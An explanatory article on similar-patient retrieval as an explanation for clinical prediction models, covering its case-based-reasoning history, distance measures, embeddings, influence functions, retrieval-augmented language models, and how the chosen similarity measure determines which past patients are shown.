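# Similar-Patient Retrieval as an Explanation in Clinical Decision Support

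## What a similar-patient explanation is

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice or information about a particular patient. Many such systems contain a prediction model, which is fitted to the records of past patients. It takes in facts about the current patient and returns the probability of some future event. Clinicians often want to know why the probability is high. One way to answer is to find the past patients who most resemble the current one and show the clinician those patients and what happened to them. The search is called similar-patient retrieval, and its result, when shown with a prediction, is a similar-patient explanation.

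Suppose a 71-year-old man is on his second day in the hospital with pneumonia, and his breathing has quickened a little overnight. At six in the morning, the ward's system marks him as high risk and shows the doctor on duty a warning with three past patients listed below it.

| | Age | Breaths per minute | Oxygen (litres per minute) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current patient | 71 | 24 | 4 | 2.1 | ? |
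| Past patient A | 68 | 26 | 4 | 2.3 | Intensive care after 9 hours |
| Past patient B | 74 | 23 | 5 | 1.9 | Intensive care after 17 hours |
| Past patient C | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2.6 | Died after 21 hours |

These patients are invented, but real models give this kind of warning. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 284,302 adult admissions at the University of Chicago to estimate the chance that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. The model resembles eCART, a score that hospitals already use. They used explanations other than similar patients, including a feature-contribution explanation, which shows how much each measurement raised or lowered the risk.

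The man on the ward is the query patient, and the hospital's records of past patients are the reference records. Patients A, B and C are his neighbours, the past patients the search returned as closest to him, and k is the number of neighbours, here three. A feature is one recorded property of a patient, such as age, breathing rate, oxygen or lactate. Brown and colleagues' model uses 55 features. The outcome is the event the model predicts, here death or a move to intensive care within a day.

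The similarity measure is the rule that turns two patient records into a score for how alike they are. McSherry (2011), in *Conversational case-based reasoning in medical decision making*, used a very simple measure that counts the features on which two records agree and divides by the number of features. McSherry's worked example has 24 records of people choosing contact lenses, each with four features, one of which is tear production. If an optician knows only that a new client's tear production is normal, the twelve records that match on this one feature out of four each score 0.25 and tie for first place. The rule suits features with a few fixed values, but it would treat the ages 70 and 71 as simply different, so a ward system needs a measure that also accounts for how far apart two values are.

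Studies in this area often measure a model's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.0.

### Three arrangements behind one screen

The doctor cannot tell from the table what role patients A, B and C played in the warning, because three different kinds of software could have produced the same screen.

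**The neighbours determine the prediction.** In k-nearest neighbours, the software finds the k closest reference records and counts how many had the outcome. If 30 of 100 neighbours deteriorated, the predicted risk is 30%. There is no other calculation, so removing a neighbour from the count changes the risk. Three neighbours would hardly be enough, because the predicted risk could then only be 0%, about 33%, about 67% or 100%. Even with this method, the screen would probably show only a few of the patients used in the calculation.

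Ang, Nambiar and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretable Intensive Care Unit Mortality Risk Calculator*, compared nearest neighbours with four other methods for predicting death within 28 days of leaving intensive care, using 36,330 stays at one American hospital. Nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.761, slightly below the best method, logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and reached 0.80. A random forest (0.764) and a neural network (0.76) did about as well as nearest neighbours. Only 7.6% of the stays ended in death, so Ang and colleagues added artificial records of patients who died, each a blend of real ones, before training the models. A doctor shown the neighbours could therefore see patients who never existed.

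**The neighbours are found after the prediction.** In this design, one model, perhaps a neural network, predicts the risk, and a separate search then finds similar past patients to show beside it. Such explanations are called post-hoc because they apply to a model that is already trained. Removing patient B from the list would not change the man's predicted risk. Whether the neighbours reveal anything about the prediction depends on how the search is linked to the model. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, describe "twin" systems that extract the weight the network gives each feature and use those weights to search for neighbours. A search without this kind of link can still find instructive patients, but they would be evidence about people like the man on the ward rather than a faithful explanation, meaning one that reflects what produced the model's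 output.

**The software shows only the similar patients.** It predicts nothing, so the clinician draws the conclusion. Strictly speaking, there is no output to explain, but the clinician still has to judge whether these patients are a fair comparison. One display in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of how clinicians use different kinds of AI information, comes close to this. It showed what earlier clinicians had done for similar patients and whether most of them had chosen the same action or had been inconsistent. Other displays in the study included a predicted risk, along with how often clinicians had chosen a given treatment for similar patients. If fewer than 10 of 100 similar patients had received the treatment, the display gave no recommendation.

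Some systems fall between these arrangements. *NECA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a patient's first six hours in intensive care to find the 100 most similar past stays, based on 27 indicators of abnormality. It then calculates what fraction of the 100 developed a particular organ problem within 6, 12, 24 and 42 hours. An ordinary prediction model uses those four fractions alongside the patient's own measurements, so the neighbours influence the predicted risk but don't determine it alone. Predictions of neurological problems improved most. On a public set of 4,000 records, a score that is higher when a model catches more events with fewer false alarms rose from 0.461 to 0.557, averaged over seven types of model. Wang and colleagues note a weakness in their second set of records, which they split into training and test data by stay, not by person. A patient's "similar patient" there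 could be the same person on another admission, which may inflate the results.

### Where the idea came from

Similar-patient explanations come from case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. The process usually has four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it does not fit, and retain the new case for later use. *Medical applications in case-based reasoning* (Holt, Bichindaritz and colleagues, 2006) dates the first medical work to the late 1980s. One of those early programs, CASEY, dealt with heart failure. It looked for a similar earlier patient, worked out which differences between the two mattered, and then either transferred the old diagnosis or tried to modify it. If neither worked, it used general rules.

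Adaptation turned out to be harder than retrieval. Schmidt and Gierl explain in *Case-based Reasoning for Medical Knowledge-based Systems* that adaptation is so difficult in medicine because cases have too many features. In their program for recognising rare syndromes in children, each case had between 40 and 130 features, and no one could write rules for every difference between two children. One response was to give up adaptation. Schmidt and Gierl call such systems "retrieval-only" and defend them partly by arguing that physicians like to see similar earlier cases but want to reason about the current patient themselves.

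Their example is ICONS, which gave early warning of kidney failure in intensive care. The unit already printed a daily kidney report with 13 measured and 33 calculated values, which were hard to interpret without special knowledge. ICONS reduced each day's values to one state of kidney function, described how that state had changed over the preceding days, and looked for earlier patients whose kidneys had followed a similar course. It used what happened next to those patients as the prognosis. Schmidt and Gierl divided the possible developments over the following three days into nine directions and searched each one separately, taking at most one similar patient from each. A doctor could therefore see a similar patient who recovered next to one whose kidneys failed, whereas all three neighbours on the ward screen above deteriorated.

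Holt and colleagues counted more than 250 papers on medical case-based reasoning by 2006, and only a few systems in clinical use.

Stamper, Todd and Macpherson (1993), in *Case-Based Explanation for Medical Diagnostic Programs*, considered showing similar, already diagnosed patients one of the most accountable ways for a machine to help with diagnosis, but found that diagnosing by nearest neighbours was often much less accurate than other statistical methods. They addressed this by basing the similarity measure on a more accurate method. For women with abdominal pain of suspected gynaecological origin, they used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Diagnosis by neighbours then became as accurate as the Bayesian method, and the new measure was as good as a plain count of differing features at matching clinicians' sense of which patients were alike.

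Two groups first used similar cases to explain a different model in 1999. *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, by Rich Caruana and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the idea to a neural network that predicted death from pneumonia. According to Keane and Kenny, the method treated patients as similar if they produced nearby values in the network's hidden layer, the stage between its inputs and its answer. The paper gave no detailed results and no trials with users. In South Korea, Shin and Park proposed using the network for prediction and the retrieved cases for explanation, and their group went on to compare several ways of extracting weights from the network. Keane and Kenny consider the Korean work more complete, although later reviews usually credit Caruana's group.

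For the same survey, Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results and read 90 papers in full. Fewer than five adequately tested whether cases helped users understand a model.

### Why it appeals, and two difficulties

The appeal of similar-patient explanations has never depended on such tests, because they fit the way doctors already think. Schmidt and Gierl describe a physician's knowledge as a mixture of textbook rules and remembered cases, some typical and some exceptional. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) likens example-based explanation to a pathologist's habit of comparing an ambiguous sample with familiar reference cases. It adds that the method is only as good as the embedding, the list of numbers a network uses to represent each image. In surgery, *Can surgeons trust AI?* (2025) uses the example of a surgeon weighing the risk of liver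 failure after a major liver operation. It proposes going further than the ward screen by showing both the similar patients and whether the model's prediction was right for each of them. The surgeon would then see how accurate the model had been for a few similar patients.

Understanding a past patient also requires no statistics. "She went to intensive care nine hours later" is easier to take in than a feature's contribution to a risk score. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, add that the cases really happened, so nobody disputes their truth, and that the explanation looks equally simple however complicated the model is. They acknowledge that users may still dispute a case's relevance. A similarity measure can contain a good deal of expert knowledge, and a user who lacks that knowledge may not see why a particular case came up. In *Gaining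 insight through Case-Based Explanation*, Cunningham and Nugent (2009) wrote that simply presenting the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, and that designers should choose cases for their usefulness as explanations.

One difficulty with using similar patients on a ward is the time it takes to read about them. Each row of the table stands for a whole hospital stay, and the doctor may have to open patient B's record to judge whether the comparison is fair while other patients wait. Hospital clinicians in Toronto raised this concern in interviews in 2019.

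The other is the meaning of "similar". Patients A, B and C resemble the man on the ward in age, breathing, oxygen and lactate, but the table does not give their diagnoses. If patient B had heart failure and no infection, her case might still be a good guide to whether he will need intensive care tonight, but not to whether his antibiotic is the right one.

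## How similar patients are retrieved and what they can explain

To find patients A, B and C, the software represents every patient as a list of numbers, computes how far each reference record is from the query patient, ranks the records by distance, and displays the nearest k under the warning.

### From a record to a list of neighbours

For the man on the ward, the list can simply be his row of the table: 71, 24, 4, 2.1. Patient C's list is 70, 25, 3, 2.6. A typical way to compare the two is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points:

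$$d(x, z) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{m} (x_j - z_j)^2}$$

Here x and z are two patients, m is the number of features, and x_j is patient x's value for feature j. The man and patient C differ by one year, one breath, one litre of oxygen and 0.5 mmol/L of lactate, so the distance between them is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25), or about 1.8. Patient B lies 3.3 away and patient A 3.6. If k were 1, the doctor would see only patient C, who died. Most of the distance to A and B comes from a three-year age difference, while lactate contributes little because its values are small. Designers therefore usually rescale or weight the features before searching.

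Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists and ignores their overall size:

$$\cos(x, z) = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j z_j^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two are orthogonal. It is nearly useless on the raw ward measurements, where all three neighbours score above 0.999 because age is the largest number in every row and lactate the smallest. It works better on embeddings, where the information is in the pattern across hundreds of numbers.

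Once the software has its k neighbours, it can turn them into a risk estimate:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(x)} y_i$$

N_k(x) is the set of the k nearest patients, and y_i is 1 if patient i had the outcome and 0 if not. Each neighbour counts equally here, though some systems give closer patients more weight. A, B and C all had the outcome, so the estimate is 100%.

Free-text notes take more work to compare, because similar patients can have very different descriptions. Alghanmi, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert (2022), in *Interpreting Patient Descriptions using Distantly Supervised Similar Case Retrieval*, searched in two stages. A fast network turned each text into an embedding and picked a small set of candidates, then a slower model re-ranked them by processing each one together with the patient's description. For a 20-year-old woman who began hearing voices after her father's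 death, the best match was a 49-year-old with cervical cancer who became delusional after losing three friends. A count of matching features would probably have ranked this case low, because the two patients differ in age and physical health, but both developed sudden psychosis after a bereavement, which is the part that matters for the diagnosis.

Which features to display is also a choice. The ward table has four columns, but the search may have used 55 features. A doctor who sees that patient B's lactate is close to the man's cannot tell whether the search retrieved B because of lactate or because of features the table omits.

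### Searching inside a neural network

A neural network processes a record in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Any of these lists can serve as the embedding. The software runs every reference record through the trained network and stores the numbers from the chosen layer. It does the same for the query patient, then measures distances as before. Caruana's group did this in 1999 with the hidden layer of their pneumonia network.

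The choice of layer affects which neighbours are retrieved. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained an image-recognition network on small pictures and searched for neighbours at each of its 20 convolutional layers. For a picture of a blue car on a white background, the earliest layers returned pictures with a lot of blue and white, whatever their shape. The middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet and headlights. The deepest layers returned vehicles in general, some of which looked quite unlike the original. When Dong and colleagues classified each picture by a vote among its neighbours, the layer affected accuracy much more than k, the number of neighbours, did. On pictures of animals and vehicles, the vote was about as accurate as the network itself at layers 16 and 19 but much less accurate at layer 15.

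Similarly, the last layers of a network that predicts death or intensive care may group patients by how much danger they are in, whatever the cause. The man with pneumonia might then have a woman with a bleeding ulcer as his nearest neighbour because the network gives both a 40% risk. *NObSP* (2026) offers a way to avoid this by comparing how two cases' features contributed to the predicted class, applying the cosine formula above to the lists of contributions. The woman would then count as similar only if mostly the same features had raised her risk.

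### The same-outcome filter

After the search, some systems apply a same-outcome filter, which shows only neighbours whose outcome matches the model's prediction. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will die, and the search returns these ten neighbours, closest first.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Survived | Survived | Died | Survived | Survived | Died | Survived | Survived | Died | Survived |
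| On screen | | | Yes | | | Yes | | | Yes | |

When a system shows only similar patients whose outcomes match the model's prediction, the display can't help a clinician catch a mistake, because it agrees with the prediction whether the prediction is right or wrong. For example, a model might predict death for a patient whose ten most similar past patients include seven survivors, among them the two closest matches. The clinician would see only the three who died, without knowing that they ranked third, sixth and ninth. If the model had predicted survival, the same search would have shown only survivors.

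In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed clinicians the three most similar patients who had the predicted outcome. Du and colleagues used the same rule in an experiment on advice from patient records. Hou and Wang's reference records held 30,420 survivors and 3,534 patients who died, so the software can find three who died to match with any patient, however healthy.

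One argument for the filter comes from Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), who write in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* that a similar example should belong to the class the model predicted. If software labels a picture a cat and offers a similar picture of a dog as the reason, the explanation seems wrong, and people may start to ignore a model that is correct.

The argument works for pictures, which have one correct label, but it works poorly for prognosis, where similar patients can have different outcomes. If a patient's true risk of death is 30%, about seven of ten similar patients should survive, and that mixture is the most informative result of the search. Removing the survivors makes a 30% risk look like a certainty. A line such as "3 of the 10 most similar patients died" above the three cases would restore most of what the filter removes. The seven survivors wouldn't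 prove the model wrong, however, since it may use information that the similarity measure leaves out.

### When neighbours explain the prediction

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes judging whether an explanation is faithful by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. On the ward, the doctor might ask whether the warning would still appear if the man were breathing 20 times a minute instead of 24.

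When the prediction is a count of neighbours, the neighbours fully explain it. Anyone with the records and the similarity measure can change the patient's breathing rate, repeat the search and recount to see whether the prediction changes. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) adds that when a patient's neighbours have the wrong outcomes, looking at them often gives developers a clue to what is wrong with the features or the distance. The retrieved text likewise explains the predictions of Alghanmi and colleagues' software, which scores each possible diagnosis by how closely the patient matches retrieved text that mentions it.

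Even so, a complete explanation may be too much to read. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) notes that neighbours with many features can be too complex for a person to interpret, although these models are reputed to be self-explanatory. A hundred neighbours with 55 features each come to 5,500 values. Wang and colleagues' intensive-care system summarises 100 neighbours as four event rates, which they argue makes the evidence from past patients open to inspection. A clinician can read the four rates but not how heavily the final model weighs them.

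Neighbours from the model's own embedding explain part of the prediction. In many networks the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer, s(x) = w · h(x) + b, where h(x) is that layer's list for patient x, w holds the weights and b is a constant. For two patients x and z it follows that

$$|s(x) - s(z)| \le \|w\| \, \|h(x) - h(z)\|$$

If two patients are close together in the network's last layer, the network must give them similar scores, so the doctor learns which past patients the model treats like the current one. Closeness doesn't guarantee that the patients had similar outcomes, and, as in any post-hoc search, the past patients play no part in calculating the current patient's score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which builds this kind of search into a language model, describes what it provides as "similarity not causation".

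Similar patients retrieved by a separate model explain very little about a prediction. Hou and Wang, for instance, trained one network to predict death and another to find similar patients. In a design like this, a developer could replace the prediction model with random guesses and the ranking of past patients would stay the same. If the system showed only patients whose outcome matched the prediction, the guess would only determine whether the clinician saw patients who survived or patients who died.

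*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) follows the usual division of explanations into intrinsic ones, where people can trace the model's own workings, and post-hoc ones. Similar patients can be either, so a hospital buying such a system has to find out whether the search for them is part of how the model makes its prediction or is run afterwards.

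### Which past patients changed the prediction

A doctor might reasonably take patient B to be one of the people from whom the model learned to give this warning. The direct way to check is to remove B from the training data, train the model again, and see how the man's predicted risk moves. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that doing this for each case in turn usually takes too much computing. Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the answer without retraining:

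$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here z is a training patient, z' is the query patient, and L is the model's error on a patient. The gradient ∇L lists how fast that error changes as each of the model's adjustable settings changes. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the final settings, and its inverse converts a training patient's gradient into an estimate of how far the settings would shift without that patient. A large positive value means that removing z would increase the error on z', so z supports the prediction. The man's outcome is still unknown, so the calculation uses the predicted outcome instead.

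The formula assumes that training has settled at the lowest point of the error, which large networks rarely reach. Another problem, which Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, is that training twice on the same data can give different models, because the starting values and the order of the cases vary. Patient B might matter in one run and barely at all in the next. The researchers propose estimating how a training case changes the distribution of predictions across runs, and they found cases that changed it drastically without necessarily moving its average.

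### Testing whether the cases track the model

Hanawa and colleagues used three tests to evaluate several ways of choosing examples, on public data sets of images, text and tables. In the first, they ranked all the training cases by similarity to a query case, once with a trained model and once with one that had random settings. If the two rankings are much the same, the examples can't be explaining what the model learned. The other two tests covered plausibility. In one, they checked whether the top example belonged to the predicted class. In the other, they merged the original classes into two broad ones and checked whether the top example came from the same original class as the query. For example, a picture of a cat correctly labelled "animal" should bring up another cat, not a frog.

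| How the examples were chosen | Ranking depends on the trained model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | No | 62% | 64% |
| Cosine similarity, raw input | No | 67% | 62% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | Yes | 89% | 64% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | No | 87% | 74% |
| Influence function | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 100% | 75% |

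Searching the raw input failed the first test because it doesn't use the model. Searching all the hidden layers together also failed, because on some data sets the trained and random networks gave similar rankings. Searching the last hidden layer passed. It was much better than searching the raw input at finding an example of the predicted class, but no better at finding one of the same subclass. In a ward system, this would mean retrieving patients who share the man's predicted outcome but may not share his illness.

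Hanawa and colleagues traced the poor performance of influence functions to a few training cases with very large gradients, which were retrieved repeatedly whatever the query was. On a ward, the same few unusual patients might appear as explanations for many different warnings. The method that did best compares only the direction of the gradients, which removes the effect of their size. Hanawa and colleagues call their three tests minimal requirements, so a method that passes them all may still explain a prediction poorly.

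Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions can find the training sentences that taught a small language model an ability. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern, or every sentence supporting a certain fact, from the training text and trained the model again. Where the second model had lost the ability, they knew that the removed sentences had taught it. They then checked whether influence functions, applied to the model trained on the full text, picked out those sentences. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. For another the figure reached only 30%, and for facts at most 35%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still loosely relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

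The most influential cases can also be a poor choice to show people. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) measured how well the gradients of ten chosen training examples could be combined to rebuild the gradient of the case being explained. On their scale, zero is no better than showing nothing. The ten most influential examples scored about −22 under both estimates they tried, while ten random examples scored −2.6 and ten examples chosen for sharing words with the case scored +22. They point out that a model can learn to handle a case from examples that contrast with it, so influential examples need not be similar to it. Their score measures relevance, which they regard as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

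Both 2026 experiments used small language models and general text, so they are only indirect evidence about patient records. Still, they undermine the assumption that the patients most similar to the man are the ones who shaped his prediction.

### Prototypes and surrogate models

Some designers avoid the question by building the cases into the model. A prototype model learns a small set of reference points during training and scores a new patient by similarity to each of them:

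$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j \,\mathrm{sim}(h(x), p_j)$$

Here p_j is a prototype, w_j its weight, and sim a similarity measure. The explanation is faithful in the same way as a count of neighbours, and clinicians have much less to read with twenty prototypes than with thousands of records. Designers can tie each prototype to a real past patient so that clinicians can examine the case. But because a prototype represents a type of patient, it may match the current patient much less closely than the nearest neighbour would. Other methods use "prototype" to mean a case that helps summarise a whole data set. Dong and colleagues note that these methods don't link individual predictions to particular cases.

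A surrogate takes the opposite approach, leaving the complicated model alone and using a simple one to imitate it. With neighbours as the surrogate, the software can try every k from 1 to 10 for each patient and keep the one whose estimate is closest to the main model's. Suppose the main model gives the patient in the filter example a 60% risk of death. Depending on k, the neighbours give estimates between 0% and 33%, so the software would choose 33%, which it reaches with three, six or nine neighbours. The 27-point gap is useful because it shows the clinician that these patients don't account for the prediction. If the screen leaves the gap out, the clinician sees only that this was the best match the software could find.

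Overall accuracy is a weak check on whether a surrogate matches the model it explains. Dong and colleagues' neighbour vote is a surrogate for the network, and at the best layers it was about as accurate. But two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, and the explanation fails in exactly those cases.

### Similar cases given to a language model

Since 2025, several systems have used similar patients as an input to a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) sets out the basic design. The software finds the most similar past patients and puts their summaries and treatments into the model's prompt, along with the current patient's summary and an instruction to suggest a treatment plan based on the similar cases. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented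 Generation* (2026) chooses patients by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of medical concepts two records share divided by the number that appear in either. Two records that share three concepts and have six distinct concepts between them score 0.5.

In these designs the similar patients are in the prompt before the model answers, so they could have affected the answer. Whether they explain it faithfully depends on how much the answer would change with different patients in the prompt, and on which part of their records changes it.

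In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used hospital discharge summaries from patients across 11 types of cancer and asked an open language model, Qwen3-8B, whether each patient would die within 90 days. The model received either the patient's summary alone or the summaries and outcomes of five past patients followed by the patient's own summary. The five were either the most similar patients or chosen at random.

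| Past patients in the prompt | Mean AUROC | Accuracy | Predicted to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.858 | 75.1% | 36% |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 82.7% | 18% |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 82.8% | 18% |

About 16% of the patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been right 83.6% of the time. Using similar patients raised the model's accuracy, but using random patients raised it just as much, and both made the model worse at ranking patients by risk. Accuracy rose because the model predicted death less often.

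Zhan and colleagues then examined which parts of the prompt changed the model's answer. The more deaths there were among the five example patients, the more the model leaned towards predicting death, even when those patients were chosen at random. The current patient's own summary had less influence than it did without the examples. The search did find informative patients, since the share of deaths among them predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.72. But the model reached 0.86 from the patient's own summary, so the examples partly replaced good information with weaker information. A better search method beat random patients by 0.021 but still did worse than the summary alone. The examples hurt a larger version of the model less, but it too ranked patients best from the summary alone.

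A tally of deaths explains most of the effect those five patients had on the answer, so a clinician who saw them beside it would probably be wrong to conclude that the model had found instructive parallels in their histories. Zhan and colleagues don't claim that similar cases never help. The study they set out to replicate, which used a larger model and summarised notes, had reported a rise in AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 for one kind of brain tumour. They also acknowledge that five extra summaries made the prompt about six times longer, which may have caused some of the loss.

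Shafiq, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, found a small benefit from similarity. Their system averages the embeddings of the three nearest past patients and gives the language model only that average. Across 1,443 prediction tasks, blanking out this input lowered the AUROC by about 0.01, and real neighbours beat random ones by almost the same amount. The advantage was not consistent enough across tasks to rule out chance (p = 0.067). The model cannot count deaths among the neighbours because it receives no outcomes, but the clinician also has little to inspect because the model receives no individual patient's record.

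An experiment outside medicine separated a past case's facts from its recorded outcome. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, gave language models borderline requests for refunds and warranty claims, each with three very similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 points. Telling the model not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models tested also followed the recorded decisions. The largest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did not, so Zhan and colleagues' result from a small model may not carry over to the strongest models.

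The past cases still influenced the models after their recorded decisions were removed. All six Claude and GPT models approved the current request less often, by 13 to 41 percentage points, when the facts of the past cases clearly justified approval than when they clearly justified denial. For example, a shower that runs cold after ten minutes seems a minor complaint next to a family with no hot water. If the same thing happens with patients, retrieving three patients on ventilators could make a patient on the ward look well by comparison.

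## How the definition of similarity decides which patients are comparable

A hospital can search the same records for the same patient and get a different nearest neighbour, with a different outcome, by changing the similarity measure. A fictional 70-year-old woman has a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL, about twice the normal level, which means her kidneys are filtering her blood poorly. Her lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, is 2.0 mmol/L. The reference records hold three patients, also called A, B and C but unrelated to those on the ward screen.

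| | Age | Creatinine | Lactate now | Lactate six hours earlier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query patient | 70 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | ? |
| A | 70 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | Died |
| B | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Recovered |
| C | 68 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | Left hospital on dialysis |

Four reasonable measures give these distances from the woman to each of them:

| Similarity measure | A | B | C | Nearest |
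|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw age, creatinine and lactate | 2.24 | 20.00 | 2.97 | A, who died |
| Each difference divided by the feature's spread | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.11 | C, on dialysis |
| The same, with squared lactate differences counted four times | 2.24 | 1.33 | 2.20 | B, who recovered |
| The same again, plus the change in lactate over six hours | 3.74 | 3.28 | 2.21 | C, on dialysis |

With raw values, B's twenty-year age gap outweighs everything else. A comes first, although A's creatinine was normal and A's lactate was twice hers.

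The usual fix is to divide each difference by the feature's standard deviation among the reference records. With standard deviations of 15 years, 1 mg/dL and 2 mmol/L, C is the closest match. A clinician who regards lactate as the best sign of danger might then count its squared difference four times, which moves B ahead of C because B's lactate is identical to the query patient's.

But B's lactate had doubled in six hours while hers had halved. The last measure adds that change as a fourth feature, with a spread of 1 mmol/L. It rejects B and returns C, whose lactate was also falling. All of these measures except the first use one formula:

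$$d(x, z) = \sqrt{\sum_{j} w_j \left(\frac{x_j - z_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

Here s_j is the spread of feature j and w_j is its weight. If the screen showed only one neighbour, the woman's doctor would read about a death, a recovery or a discharge on dialysis, depending on the similarity measure, with no sign that another measure would have selected a patient with a different outcome.

### What each choice brings in or shuts out

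If the measure leaves out a feature, patients who differ on it can count as close matches. Without age, B's distance from the woman is zero. Adding a feature can move the closest match down the ranking. Suppose the records also show that creatinine a year ago was 1.0 for the woman and for A, 1.1 for B and 1.9 for C. C's kidneys were already damaged by then, whereas the woman's have failed recently. If the scaled measure includes this older value, with a spread of 1, C drops from first place to last, at a distance of 1.43, and B comes first at 1.34.

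Scaling matters because the units are arbitrary. Many countries report creatinine in µmol/L, where 1 mg/dL is about 88. In those units, A's raw distance from the woman is about 88, and C becomes the nearest patient at 2.97. Dividing by the spread removes this problem but makes every distance depend on who else is in the database. If the hospital added children's records and the spread of ages grew from 15 years to 25, B's distance would fall from 1.33 to 0.80 and B would become the woman's nearest neighbour, even though none of the four patients had changed.

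The weights affect which features a close match can differ on. Under the scaled measure, C is a closer match than B until the squared lactate difference is weighted about one and a half times as heavily as the others. Two designers who both think lactate is "somewhat more important" than age could therefore choose weights that show the doctor different patients.

Missing values can make a patient look more similar than they are. If nobody had measured C's lactate, C's distance from the woman would shrink from 1.11 to 0.13 if the software skipped the value, or to 0.28 if it filled the gap with a hospital average of, say, 1.5. Whether a value is missing can also be informative, since doctors tend to order a lactate test when they are worried. In a set of ovarian tumour records, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, found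 that 31% of patients lacked a value for CA125, a blood marker, and that the gaps were related to how the tumour looked on ultrasound. Software can treat "not measured" as a feature, so that patients count as more similar when their doctors made the same decision about testing.

When software compares patients by diagnosis code, the result depends on how finely it compares the codes. In the international ICD-10 system, J13 is pneumonia caused by one particular bacterium and J18.9 is pneumonia with no organism identified. Software treats these as different illnesses if it compares full codes or only their first three characters. If it compares whole blocks of codes, it groups them together, along with other pneumonias that may need different drugs. Simply counting shared codes also gives a common condition such as high blood pressure the same weight as a rare one. Coding staff often finish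 a patient's list of codes after discharge, so a past patient's record may include diagnoses that nobody could have known when that patient was at the current patient's stage of care.

The time window determines which of each patient's measurements the software compares. If it used the highest lactate from the past six hours instead of the latest, the woman's value would be 4.0, matching A's. A would then be the nearest patient in the scaled measure, at a distance of 1.00, although A was getting worse while she was getting better. Designers must also decide which event to count time from. Six hours after admission, a patient who came in at the first symptom is at a different stage of illness from one who waited three days.

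Free text can bring in patients whom the structured data would not match, as it did with the two bereaved patients in Alghanmi and colleagues' search. It can also rule out a neighbour who matches closely in the structured data. If the woman's notes record that she would refuse dialysis, for example, C's course is not open to her. But notes also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to illness, such as a department's template or text copied from the previous day.

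### Why no measure is neutral

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that there is no one true measure of similarity, so none of these measures can be it, and a longer list of features would not produce one. Any two things share some property, so if one shared property were enough, everything would be similar to everything. If similarity required sharing every property, no two things would be similar.

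Counting shared properties does not help either. Goodman treats having a property as belonging to the group of things that have it. Among n things, any two share 2^(n−2) groups. The woman, A, B and C make four, so she shares four groups with each of the others, and all three tie. To break the tie, someone has to say that some groups matter, such as "people with failing kidneys", and others don't, such as "the woman and A".

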